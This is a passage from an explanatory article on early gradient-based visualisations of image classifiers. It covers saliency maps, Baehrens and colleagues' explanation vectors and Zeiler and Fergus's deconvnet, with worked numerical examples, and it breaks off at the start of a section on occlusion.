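# What early visualisations of deep networks show: the learned function or the signal in the input

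## What a picture of a network's response can mean

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a number for each category it can report, such as "cat" or "fire engine". Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights adjusted by training on example images. Nobody can tell from the weights why a network classified a particular photograph as a cat. To get around this, several research groups between 2009 and 2014 proposed carrying the network's output for one image backwards through the layers to the input and drawing the result as a picture the size of the image. The best known of these methods are gradient explanation vectors, saliency maps, deconvnet projections and guided backpropagation. They share most of their calculations and often produce convincing pictures, but researchers still disagree about what the pictures show.

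### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number lies between 0 (black) and 255 (white), as Birchfield explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and a colour image has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. Written in a single column, the numbers form a vector, so a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a vector of 784 numbers. The small network that Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) use as an example in *Lecture 5* of their Stanford course takes a 32 by 32 colour image, or 3,072 numbers, and returns ten. Conversely, any list of 3,072 numbers, whatever they represent, can be arranged in the same grids and displayed as a picture.

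A network that treats the image as a plain list ignores which pixels are neighbours. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a thought experiment in which scrambling the pixels of every training image in the same way and retraining such a network would leave its accuracy unchanged, although a person would see only static. Convolutional networks are designed to use information about which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, nine for a 3 by 3 filter. The weights stay the same at every position, so a vertical edge produces the same response wherever it lies. Each filter produces a new grid of numbers, and the next layer applies its own filters to those grids.

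Two operations come between the convolutions. A rectifier, or ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Max-pooling divides a grid into small neighbourhoods and keeps only the largest value in each, which shrinks the grid and makes the exact position of a feature matter less. The last layers combine the remaining values into one number per class, called the class score or logit. The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) examined in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* had five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others, and produced 1,000 class scores. It was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

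Class scores can have any size and either sign. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

A softmax converts class scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second and third scores each fall by 1, the probability of the first class rises to 0.84, even though its own score is unchanged. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score rather than the probability when they searched for images that produce a strong response for a given class. Maximising the probability would have favoured images that merely look unlike the other classes.

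### The input gradient

If one pixel value rises by a tiny amount while all the others stay fixed, the class score changes by some multiple of that amount. The input gradient is the list of these multiples, one for every pixel value. One could find it by changing each value slightly in turn and rerunning the network each time, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need more than 150,000 runs. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, finds the whole list in one backward pass. It uses the chain rule of calculus, which states that rates of change multiply when one quantity affects a second and the second affects a third.

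A network with three pixels is enough to show the steps. The pixels have the values 5, 2 and 4, and the only filter has the weights 1 and −1, so it subtracts from each pixel the neighbour on its right. The filter outputs are 5 − 2 = 3 and 2 − 4 = −2, which the rectifiers turn into 3 and 0. The class score is twice the first value plus the second, or 2 × 3 + 0 = 6. In the table below, the forward values run from bottom to top and the backward pass from top to bottom.

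| Stage | Forward values | Rate of change of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 6 | 1 |
| After the rectifiers | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |
| After the filter | 3, −2 | 2, 0 |
| Pixels | 5, 2, 4 | 2, −2, 0 |

The backward pass begins with the weights of the last step, 2 and 1. At the rectifiers it keeps the 2, because the forward value there was positive. It replaces the 1 with zero, because a small change to −2 leaves the rectifier's output at zero. Each pixel's rate is then the sum of the rates at the filter outputs it contributed to, each multiplied by the connecting weight. This gives 2 × 1 = 2 for the first pixel, 2 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −2 for the second, and zero for the third. Raising the first pixel from 5 to 5.1 does raise the score from 6 to 6.2, as its rate of 2 predicts. Simonyan and colleagues point out that the step from filter outputs back to pixels is again a convolution, with the filter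 flipped. If the example had included max-pooling, the backward pass would have sent the whole rate there to the position that held the largest value.

Much of the later dispute is about the treatment of rectifiers. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of another online textbook, describes the deconvnet as equivalent to the gradient method except in how it handles them.

The example also shows that a bright pixel can have a zero gradient, as the third pixel does with its value of 4. The gradient is only valid near the image where it was computed. If the third pixel drops from 4 to 1, the second filter output becomes positive, its rectifier lets the value through, and the gradient changes from (2, −2, 0) to (2, −1, −1). Simonyan and colleagues make the general point that the gradient gives a linear approximation to the class score in the neighbourhood of one image.

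Researchers still use input gradients in this plain form. *STAR* (2026), a paper on controlling robots with models that turn camera images into actions, measures the share of the gradient that falls on the object the robot is meant to handle. It takes a larger share as a sign that the object influences the action.

### Function, signal and attribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, distinguished three things that a picture of a network's response can show. It can describe the function, the operation the network uses to compute its output from the input. It can show the signal, the part of the input that varies with the output and so triggered the response. Or it can give an attribution, which divides the output into contributions from individual pixels.

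In the three-pixel network, the gradient (2, −2, 0) describes the function. Multiplying each rate by its pixel value gives 10, −4 and 0, which form an attribution because they add up to the score of 6. Other attributions could also add up to 6. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares the main families of attribution methods and concludes that all of them depend on assumptions, for example about what it means for a pixel to be absent. Finding the signal takes more than the weights and a single image, because the signal depends on how pixel values vary together across many images.

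The difference matters to anyone who acts on the picture. A doctor looking at a scan may want to know which tissue raised the score for "tumour". The input gradient shows which changes to the scan would raise the score further, and those changes may be outside that tissue.

### What all images have in common

Photographs complicate the interpretation because their pixel values are far from random. The light at one point is a good predictor of the light at the next (*Spatial regularities*, draft textbook chapter, 2025). *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) reviews measurements showing that neighbouring pixels correlate strongly in brightness and that the correlation falls with distance. It also describes an experiment in which Daniel Kersten asked people to fill in missing pixels in an image with 16 grey levels. From the share of correct guesses,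 Kersten estimated that a pixel carried about 1.4 bits of information, compared with 4 bits if the levels were completely unpredictable.

Correlations between pairs of pixels are only part of the regularity in natural images. A photograph still shows its lines and edges after those correlations are removed, and artificial noise with the same correlations has no edges or contours. "Input statistics" covers both the correlations and the edges, contours and textures that recur in images of almost anything. These regularities can shape filters without a classification task. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe a model that learned, without labels, to rebuild small patches of natural scenes from as few components as possible. Its components still came out as small, oriented, edge-like patterns. Crisp edges in a picture drawn from a classifier are therefore weak evidence about how that classifier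 separates cats from dogs.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps that several explanation methods produced for a trained classifier with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the detected edges, and the edges often fell on features a person would consider relevant to the class. The paper warns of confirmation bias. For example, someone who knows that a photograph contains a bird sees a bird-shaped outline and credits the network with finding the bird.

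The same paper shows how a true gradient can resemble an edge drawing. In a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a rectifier at each position and a sum over all the outputs, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine rectifiers around it are active. The same rectifiers are active throughout a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient there is constant. At the border of a roof, the pattern of active rectifiers changes and so does the gradient, which makes the border visible in the picture. The effect doesn't require learning, since a random filter also produces it. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deep networks, but they derive it only for the single layer.

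Recent applied papers have tried to measure how much of a given map comes from the image. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of explanation maps for mammography, includes a control map that marks small spots standing out from their surroundings, without using a classifier. If a method's results differ more between patient groups than the control map's do, the images alone cannot explain the difference.

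Other papers replace trained weights with random ones and check what survives in the map. *FedXCrop* (2026) did this for a crop-disease classifier, using SmoothGrad, a method that averages the maps from many noisy copies of an image. With the final classifying layer randomised, the maps kept a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, which *FedXCrop* attributes largely to low-level image structure. But the correlation dropped to 0.26 once every layer was random, so the trained early filters must also have contributed a good deal. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) gives a clearer case, a steering network for which the correlation was still 0.56 after full randomisation, when no learned weights remained to account for it.

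*Saliency Maps* shows a dog that a well-known network classified as a greyhound with a probability of 35%. It seems sensible that the gradient picture marks the dog, but odd that it also marks some areas around a book beside it. The method may have gone wrong, or the network may really have responded to the book. Looking harder at the picture can't settle which, because there is no known correct explanation of a deep network's response to check it against.

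### Why begin with a linear model

An explanation of a linear model can be checked against a known answer. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. This is the simplest neural network, a single unit with no rectifier. Its input gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every image. If experimenters also generate the data themselves, they know exactly which part of each input carries the quantity of interest and which part is interference. Kindermans and colleagues argue that explanation methods should give the right result in this case before anyone relies on them for networks with millions of parameters.

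Simonyan and colleagues introduced saliency maps with a linear model, and thought it easy to see that the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. Kindermans and colleagues constructed a case with two pixels, where the first holds the wanted quantity plus interference and the second holds only the interference. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, although the second pixel on its own carries no information about the wanted quantity. The model needs the second pixel to cancel the interference, but that pixel is not part of the signal, so whether it is "important" depends on whether the question is about the model's operation or the signal. Brain-imaging researchers already had separate names for the weights (the filter) and for the direction in which the data change with the wanted quantity (the pattern). In *Investigating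 the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) found it striking that explanation methods for neural networks relied mainly on the gradient, when neuroimaging researchers considered it unsuitable for interpretation.

The linear test cannot rank methods that depart from the true gradient only at the rectifiers, though, because they all give the same result on a model without rectifiers. It also cannot expose the edge effect. Adebayo and colleagues note that the gradient of a linear model with random weights looks like white noise, while a single random convolution followed by rectifiers is enough to bring out the edges. Failing the linear test is therefore serious evidence against a method, since the complexity of deep networks cannot explain the failure, but passing it is little evidence of what the method will draw for a network with rectifiers.

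## 2009 to 2010: Baehrens and colleagues explain single decisions with gradients

One fixed list of weights describes all of a linear model's decisions, but in a nonlinear classifier an input value can decide one case and make no difference to another. A single ranking of the inputs may therefore be wrong for many individual cases. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using a gradient to compute a separate explanation for each case. They drew some of the results as pictures of handwritten digits, but the method works for any numerical inputs, and their largest test was in chemistry.

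Their introductory example has two inputs and a class whose members fill a right-angled triangle in the plane. A method that ranks the inputs over the whole data set finds, correctly, that the two are equally important. But near the horizontal or vertical side, only one input affects whether a point falls inside the triangle, while both affect it near the sloping side and at the corners.

### Sensitivity analysis before 2009

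The basic calculation was already familiar. In *Neural Nets Tell Why* (1991), Klimasauskas showed programmers how to find out why a network had refused someone credit. The procedure changes each input slightly and reruns the network to estimate the input gradient, which Klimasauskas called sensitivity.

In the article's example, the applicant's output is 0.3 and approval requires 0.5. A 10% higher income raises the output to 0.60, 10% lower expenses raise it to 0.40, and owning a home instead of renting raises it only to 0.31. Klimasauskas therefore gave low income as the main reason for the refusal, but warned that the figures apply only to this applicant. An input with no effect here could have a large effect when combined with other values. Hashem's *Sensitivity analysis for feedforward artificial neural networks with differentiable activation functions* (1992) derives formulas for such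 sensitivities, including second-order ones, which measure how the sensitivities change.

Other researchers wanted one explanation for a whole data set. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, trained a network on 64 brain scans to predict how often the people in the scanner moved their eyes. They defined the saliency of a voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, as how much removing it changed the network's training error. The error covers all the scans, so the result is a single map of the brain. The map had a large cluster in the visual cortex, which agreed with other analyses of the same scans. Simonyan and colleagues later used the name "saliency map" for gradient pictures of single images.

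In their abstract, Baehrens and colleagues call decision trees the only existing method that could explain a single decision. The credit example shows that this claim was too strong. Their own survey of earlier work also includes methods that explain one prediction by leaving out inputs or varying them one at a time. They introduced a definition based on class probabilities, which covers changes in any combination of inputs, and a procedure for classifiers without a usable gradient.

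### The gradient of a class probability

The definition starts from an ideal case. Suppose someone knew the true probability of each class for every possible input. The best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, would always choose the most probable class. The explanation vector for an input x₀ is the gradient of the probability that the true class is a different one:

ζ(x₀) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g*(x₀) | X = x), evaluated at x = x₀

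Here X is the input, Y is the class and g*(x₀) is the class that the Bayes classifier chooses for x₀. The vector has one entry for each input value. If an entry is large, whether positive or negative, that input value strongly affects the decision at x₀. If the entry is positive, raising the input value makes the chosen class less likely. The vector points in the direction in which the probability of the chosen class falls fastest.

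In practice nobody knows the true probabilities. For two classes, and a trained model that gives the probability p(x) of the positive class, Baehrens and colleagues use the gradient of the model's own output:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x₀)

The signs now refer to the positive class, so a positive entry means that raising the corresponding feature makes the positive class more likely. For an input that the model already assigns to the positive class, reversing all the signs in the vector gives the direction that leads out of that class.

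For example, a model with two inputs might compute the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ and turn it into a probability with p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). By the chain rule, the explanation vector is p(1 − p) times (2, −1). At an input where p is 0.8, this gives (0.32, −0.16), so raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the probability by about 0.03. Where p is 0.99, the vector is only about (0.02, −0.01), although the gradient of the score is still (2, −1). Gradients of probabilities shrink as the probability approaches 0 or 1, which is one reason later researchers distinguished them from gradients of raw class scores.

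For their own direct gradients, Baehrens and colleagues used Gaussian process classification. This method scores a new point by its similarity to the training points and also estimates how uncertain the score is. If f(x) is the score and v(x) its variance, the probability is

p(x) = Φ(f(x) / √(1 + v(x)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. High uncertainty pulls the probability towards 0.5. The explanation vector therefore has two parts, one for the change in the score and one for the change in the uncertainty.

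### Classifiers that return only a label

Many popular classifiers of the time gave no probability to differentiate. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new point by a vote among the k closest training examples, so its output jumps from one label to another. A support vector machine computes a continuous function whose sign gives the label, but with a common similarity measure this function approaches zero far from the training data. On the outer side of a cluster, its gradient then points the wrong way, as if moving further from the other class made that class more likely.

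Baehrens and colleagues got around this by building an imitation of the classifier and differentiating the imitation. They first run the classifier, g, on the training points and keep the labels it gives, whether or not they are correct. On each point they then place a bell-shaped bump of width σ, a technique known as Parzen windows. The probability of a class at x is the combined height of the bumps with that label, divided by the combined height of all the bumps:

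p̂(c | x) = Σ_{i: g(x_i) = c} k(x − x_i) / Σ_i k(x − x_i), with k(z) = exp(−|z|² / 2σ²)

Baehrens and colleagues choose the width for which the imitation and g give different labels to the fewest test points. The explanation vector is the gradient of the imitation's probability that the input belongs to a class other than the one g assigned. Because g can label any number of extra points, the data for fitting the imitation is in principle unlimited, but they warn that the fitting needs care when the inputs have many dimensions.

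Their formula for this vector is long, but it simplifies. Let q be the imitation's probability at z for all labels other than the one g gave. Let m_own be the average of the training points that share z's label and m_other the average of the rest, with nearby points counting for more in both averages. Then

ζ̂(z) = (q(1 − q) / σ²) × (m_other − m_own)

The vector runs from a local average of the input's own class to a local average of the other classes. If the inputs are images, it is the difference between two average images, multiplied by a number. The classifier's weights and scores don't appear in it.

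The width of the bumps strongly affects the explanations. In the journal version, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) compared three widths for a support vector machine with two inputs. A width of 0.00069 matched the classifier most closely, but it gave explanations only at the class boundaries and zero vectors everywhere else. A width of 0.1 also gave vectors inside the class regions, pointing towards the other class, which they considered more useful in practice. At a width of 1.0, only two directions were left, and some vectors pointed the wrong way. The simplified formula explains this, because with very wide bumps all training points count about equally, so m_own and m_other become the averages of the whole classes and every vector lies along the line between them. Getting an explanation for every point may therefore require a less accurate imitation of the classifier.

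### Flowers and handwritten digits

The Iris data set contains the petal and sepal lengths and widths of 150 flowers from three species. Baehrens and colleagues trained a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, with k = 4, to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species. The classifier misclassified 3 of the 100 training flowers and 4 of the 50 test flowers. The best Parzen imitation of it had a width of 0.26 and an error of 3%.

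The vectors for the other two species both pointed towards *versicolor*, but from opposite sides. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor*, and *Iris virginica* has larger ones, so larger petals would bring a *setosa* flower closer to *versicolor* and take a *virginica* flower further away. A ranking of features for the whole data set could show that petal size matters, but not this difference in direction.

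The digits were twos and eights from the USPS collection, in images of 16 by 16 pixels. A support vector machine trained on 47 twos and 53 eights classified all 100 correctly and misclassified 5% of another 100. The Parzen imitation gave a different label from the support vector machine for 2% of the test digits. Each explanation vector had 256 entries, one per pixel, so Baehrens and colleagues could display it as an image next to the digit. They also added the vector to the digit in equal steps, without recomputing it after each step, to produce a row of gradually altered digits.

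The picture for one of the twos highlighted the strokes that would complete an eight. Baehrens and colleagues concluded that the classifier had labelled the digit a two because those strokes were missing. The highlighted pixels are blank in the original, so the picture doesn't show the part of the input that set off the response. A dash had also ended up among the twos by mistake, and its vector still showed which parts to add and which to remove.

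The vectors for the eights were less successful. Some altered eights never turned into twos, probably because the originals lay deep inside the cloud of eights. The vectors were also less pronounced on test digits than on training digits. Baehrens and colleagues showed selected examples and did not count how many altered digits the support vector machine assigned to the other class.

### Toxic substructures

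The chemistry experiment used the direct gradient of a Gaussian process classifier. The Ames test is a standard laboratory test for compounds that cause mutations in DNA, which drug developers need to avoid. Baehrens and colleagues had Ames results for 6,512 compounds and described each by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained the classifier on 2,000 compounds and computed an explanation vector for each of the other 4,512. Given one mutagenic and one non-mutagenic compound, the classifier ranked the mutagenic one higher about 84% of the time.

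Chemists already knew of some substructures that cause mutations and others that counteract them, but the classifier was not given this information. Nine of the ten known toxic substructures had mainly positive gradients, so adding them raised the predicted probability of mutations. All five known detoxifying substructures had mainly negative gradients. When all 142 substructures were ranked by average gradient, the nine toxic ones had a mean rank of 19. The detoxifying ones had a mean rank of 138, close to the 140 they would have had in the last five places. The tenth toxic substructure, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. Very few compounds contained it, and the random split left too few of them in the training set.

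These averages could also have come from a method that ranks inputs for the whole data set, but individual explanations were necessary to see that steroids were an exception. Epoxides, one of the toxic substructures, had gradients slightly below zero in almost all steroids that contained them, and positive gradients in almost all other compounds that did. Chemists had discussed this immunity of steroids as early as 1983. Baehrens and colleagues tested whether the gradients for steroids and for the other compounds could have the same distribution, and obtained a p-value of 0.00. The same test on randomly chosen compounds against the rest gave 0.12. Aliphatic nitrosamine also seemed less toxic in steroids, though less clearly, and Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this in the pharmaceutical literature.

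The results are good evidence that the classifier had learned some real chemistry and that its gradients reveal it. They are weaker evidence for any single compound's explanation vector, since the comparison concerns distributions over many compounds. Substructure counts are also whole numbers, so the smallest possible change to a compound is much larger than the tiny change a gradient describes. The comparison would also have failed if the gradients were correct but the model was bad. On the triangle data, for example, a linear model missed the shape of the class, and its explanation vectors reflected the model instead of the triangle.

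### Where the gradient vanishes or misleads

Baehrens and colleagues recognised that a gradient is zero at a peak. They drew three clusters side by side, with the middle one in a different class from the outer two. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the explanation vector there is zero, even though horizontal position decides the class.

Their remedy is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how a function curves. Suppose, near the centre, the probability of leaving the class is 0.1 + 0.5x₁². Its gradient at the centre is zero, but its second derivative is 1 along x₁ and zero along x₂. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the direction of strongest upward curvature, which here is the x₁ axis. This identifies x₁ as the relevant input but not whether to raise or lower it, since moving either way leads out of the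 class.

Where the probability is completely flat, the gradient and the Hessian are both zero. For such cases, Baehrens and colleagues suggested wider Parzen windows. Klimasauskas had similarly proposed that, for networks, the change in the input be increased until the output responds.

Another weakness of Gaussian process classifiers is that they return a probability of 0.5 far from the training data. Where the model predicts the negative class, the probability is below 0.5, so moving away from the data raises it. Near the edge of the data, the explanation vectors can therefore point away from all the training examples, including the positive ones. Baehrens and colleagues argue that these vectors are too short to interfere with the search for influential inputs. But this only helps a reader who can see the lengths. In their plot with all arrows at the same length, the misleading arrows look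 as definite as the others.

Outliers in the training data also affect gradients more than they affect predictions. Baehrens and colleagues proposed averaging the gradients in a small box around the input, which smooths out the effect of a single outlier. *SmoothGrad* (2017) credits them among the originators of gradient maps and applies similar averaging to image networks, where maps of raw gradients are typically noisy.

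### Same labels, same explanation

Whether two models get different explanations depends on the version of the method. The direct gradient is computed from the model itself. The Parzen version uses only the labels the model assigns and the positions of the training points, so classifiers that agree on all labels get exactly the same explanation, as Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge.

Classifiers that give the same labels can work very differently. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that for any two-class classifier, another can give every input the same label but have almost any gradient, except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary. Their proof takes an unrelated function and adds a constant in each region to make its sign match the label, which leaves the gradient unchanged.

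For example, a classifier of a single number x could use x itself as the score, so that positive numbers belong to the positive class. Its gradient is 1 everywhere. A second classifier could use sin x + 2 for positive numbers and sin x − 2 for negative ones, with a steep join at zero. Both classifiers give the same labels because sin x always lies between −1 and 1. But away from the join, the second classifier's gradient is cos x, which is negative for half of all inputs. For those inputs, a small increase in x lowers the score for the positive class.

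Trained models also differ in their gradients, though less drastically. Black and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy that predicted credit risk from a German data set. On average, the models agreed on fewer than two of the five inputs that mattered most to their decisions.

An imitation built from labels can't reveal such differences. It shows how inputs with one label differ from nearby inputs with another, which is closer to the signal in the data than to the function the classifier computes. The readable strokes in the pictures of twos and eights come from averages of real digits, and a classifier that gave the same labels but relied on quite different pixels would have produced the same pictures.

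## 2013: Zeiler and Fergus project a unit's activity back to pixels

In 2012, a convolutional network built by Krizhevsky and colleagues won the classification task of the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition in recognising the contents of photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 16.4% of the test photographs, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that nobody clearly understood why such networks worked so well, which left researchers to improve them by trial and error. Whereas Baehrens and colleagues had explained a classifier's final decision about a single input, Zeiler and Fergus wanted to show "what input pattern originally caused a given activation" in single units of the network's intermediate layers.

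### What earlier methods left out

A first-layer filter is easy to draw because each of its weights corresponds to a pixel position. Weights in higher layers apply to the outputs of other filters, so they can't be drawn in the same way. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues instead searched for the image that most excites a unit, following the gradient from some starting image. Zeiler and Fergus objected that this search needs a careful choice of starting image, and that a single best image gives no information about the unit's invariances, the changes to the input that leave its response roughly the same. For example, a unit may respond to dogs' faces from both the front and the side, but one image can't show that it responds to both.

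In 2010, Le and colleagues tried to recover the invariances by computing the Hessian around the best image, which indicates the directions in which the response falls slowly. Zeiler and Fergus thought this quadratic approximation was too simple for the invariances of higher layers. They proposed collecting several real images that strongly excite the same feature and showing the structure in each that causes the response. Other researchers were already displaying patches cropped from such images, but a crop contains everything in that part of the photograph, whether or not the unit responded to it.

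### The deconvnet step by step

The method takes its name from the "deconvolutional network" that Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011) described in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*. They trained that network without labels to rebuild images from a small number of active features, so it normally ran from features down to pixels. The 2013 deconvnet runs in the same direction but is not itself trained, because it uses the filters of an already trained classifier.

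The outputs of one filter at all positions form a feature map, and each value in the map is the activation of one unit. To project an activation back to the pixels, Zeiler and Fergus proceed as follows:

1. Run an image through the classifier. At each max-pooling step, record which position in each neighbourhood held the largest value. These records are the switches.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
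3. Unpool: put each value back at the position recorded by its switch and fill the other positions with zeros.
4. Rectify: turn negative values into zero.
5. Filter: convolve the result with the transposed weights, which in practice means the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally.
6. Repeat the last three steps for each lower layer until the values reach the pixels. Where a layer has no pooling, there is nothing to unpool.

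The three-pixel image used earlier, with values 5, 2 and 4, can illustrate the procedure. Suppose the first layer has two filters. The "fall" filter has weights 1 and −1 and responds where brightness falls from left to right. The "rise" filter has weights −1 and 1 and responds where brightness rises. After the rectifiers, the fall map holds 3 and 0, and the rise map holds 0 and 2. Max-pooling over each whole map keeps the 3 and the 2, and switches record that they came from the first and second positions respectively. A second-layer unit doubles the fall value and subtracts the rise value, so its activation is 2 × 3 − 2 = 4. The table traces this 4 back to the pixels.

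| Step | Fall map | Rise map |
|---|---|---|
| Apply second-layer weights, transposed | 8 | −4 |
| Unpool | 8, 0 | 0, −4 |
| Rectify | 8, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Apply first-layer filters, transposed | 8, −8, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two results add up to (8, −8, 0), which shows the fall in brightness between the first two pixels. The third pixel is blank even though it affects the unit. The unit's input gradient is (2, −1, −1), so darkening the third pixel would raise the activation. The projection lost this information because the rise map had lowered the activation, so its value on the way down was negative and rectification set it to zero.

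In the 2014 conference version, Zeiler and Fergus note that the procedure resembles ordinary backpropagation from a single activation, except that it treats rectifiers differently and omits contrast normalisation, which rescales responses across feature maps. They also tried the true gradient's rule for rectifiers, which depends on the forward values, and report in a footnote that the pictures were "significantly less clear". They justified their own rule by arguing that the reconstructed feature maps should be positive, like the originals.

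### What the image contributes

The filtering step uses only the learned weights, and the rectification step is a fixed rule that uses no record of the forward pass. The image affects the projection through the size of the chosen activation, which scales the whole projection, and through the switches. In the example, pixel values of 3, 5 and 2 would also give the unit an activation of 4, but the fall in brightness would be on the right. The projection would then be (0, 8, −8), and it would differ from the original only because the switches were different.

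In deep networks, the switches can change much more than the position of an edge. Using their 2011 model, Zeiler and colleagues projected activations from one fourth-layer feature map back to pixels for photographs of faces, cougars, a sunflower and a schooner, and obtained quite different pictures. When they replaced the recorded positions, spreading each value evenly over its pooling neighbourhood blurred the reconstructions, and always placing it in the centre made them jittery.

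A classifier gave a similar result in January 2013. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus trained networks that choose the pooled position at random, with larger activations more likely to be chosen. They then used a deconvnet to project the third-layer activations for a picture of a horse back to pixels. When positions were chosen as in training, the projections resembled those from max-pooling, which contained many of the edges in the input. When every position was equally likely, almost all the structure disappeared, especially if the change was made in the lower layers. The weights were the same in both cases, so the weights alone did not produce the image of the horse.

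Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that a projection resembles a small piece of the original image because the switches are specific to that image. They also cautioned that projections are not samples from the model, because no generative process is involved. The deconvnet redraws structure from an existing photograph, whereas a generative model could draw a dog that was never photographed.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, put the limitation more strongly, arguing that because of the switches the deconvnet "does *not* directly visualize learned features". Their network had no max-pooling, so they could run the procedure without switches or an input image. This produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for higher ones. They attributed this to units in higher layers responding to many different patterns,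 so that no single picture can represent what excites them. On this account, choosing one image makes a high-layer projection readable. Later work found that, with max-pooling, deconvnet pictures are readable even in a network with random weights.

### Nine images for each feature map

Zeiler and Fergus examined a network with five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers and a softmax. They trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, which took about 12 days on one graphics processor. They then selected feature maps at random and found each one's nine strongest activations across the validation images, which were not used to adjust the weights. They projected each activation separately and displayed the nine projections next to the corresponding patches of the photographs.

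Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had feature maps for textures such as mesh, and one for text. Layer 4 was more specific to classes, with maps for dogs' faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

The projections can reveal a shared feature that someone looking only at the patches might miss. The nine patches for one feature map in layer 5 seem to have little in common, because the objects in the foreground are all different, but the projections show mainly the grass behind them.

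The nine pictures combine two kinds of evidence. The network's responses determine which photographs appear, so nine dogs' faces are evidence about the unit even before anyone runs the deconvnet. The projections then indicate which part of each photograph caused the response. They depend on the switches, so nine sharp projections of dogs are not nine independent confirmations that the unit stores the details of a dog.

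Zeiler and Fergus also checked, without projections, how invariance grows through the layers. They shifted, enlarged and rotated five images and measured how much the activations changed. Small changes to the image had a large effect in the first layer but a much smaller one in the seventh. The final output was stable when they shifted or enlarged the image, but generally not when they rotated it, unless the object had rotational symmetry.

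Zeiler and Fergus also followed features through training by projecting each map's strongest activation at eight points between the first and 64th epochs (passes through the training images). The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while features in the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50, which they took as a reason not to stop training early. The sequences contain sudden jumps when a different photograph becomes the one with the strongest activation, so a jump doesn't imply an equally sudden change in the weights.

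### Redesigning the first layers

Zeiler and Fergus also used the projections to revise the design of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network. Its first-layer filters were 11 by 11 pixels and moved four pixels at a time, a stride of 4. When visualised, these filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the large stride, and it disappeared when they reduced the stride to 2 and the filters to 7 by 7 pixels.

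The redesigned network also classified images more accurately. Its top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, was 16.5% on the validation images, down from 18.1% for Zeiler and Fergus's copy of the original network. An average of six networks, one of them with wider middle layers, had an error of 14.8% on the test images, compared with 16.4% for Krizhevsky and colleagues' average of five.

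The gain from the first-layer changes alone is less clear. The redesigned network also had denser connections between its middle layers than the original. And in a doctoral thesis, Zeiler (2014), in *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, reported a network that kept the large filters and stride but had many more feature maps in layers 3 to 5. Its error was 16.4%, slightly lower than that of the redesigned network. Combining the results from the thesis and the paper gives the following top-5 validation errors:

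| First-layer design | Original width of layers 3 to 5 | Wider layers 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 by 11 filters, stride 4 | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| 7 by 7 filters, stride 2 | 16.5% | 16.0% |

With wide middle layers, the new first-layer design reduced the error by only 0.4 percentage points. The projections revealed a real fault, but researchers could have recovered most of the lost accuracy by widening the middle layers, without knowing about the fault.

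The method's reputation also benefited from the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Zeiler's company Clarifai won the classification task with an error of 11.7%, using an average of several large networks. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the team used the visualisation technique to choose their architectures. No comparison shows how much that choice contributed to the result.

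### Covering up parts of the image

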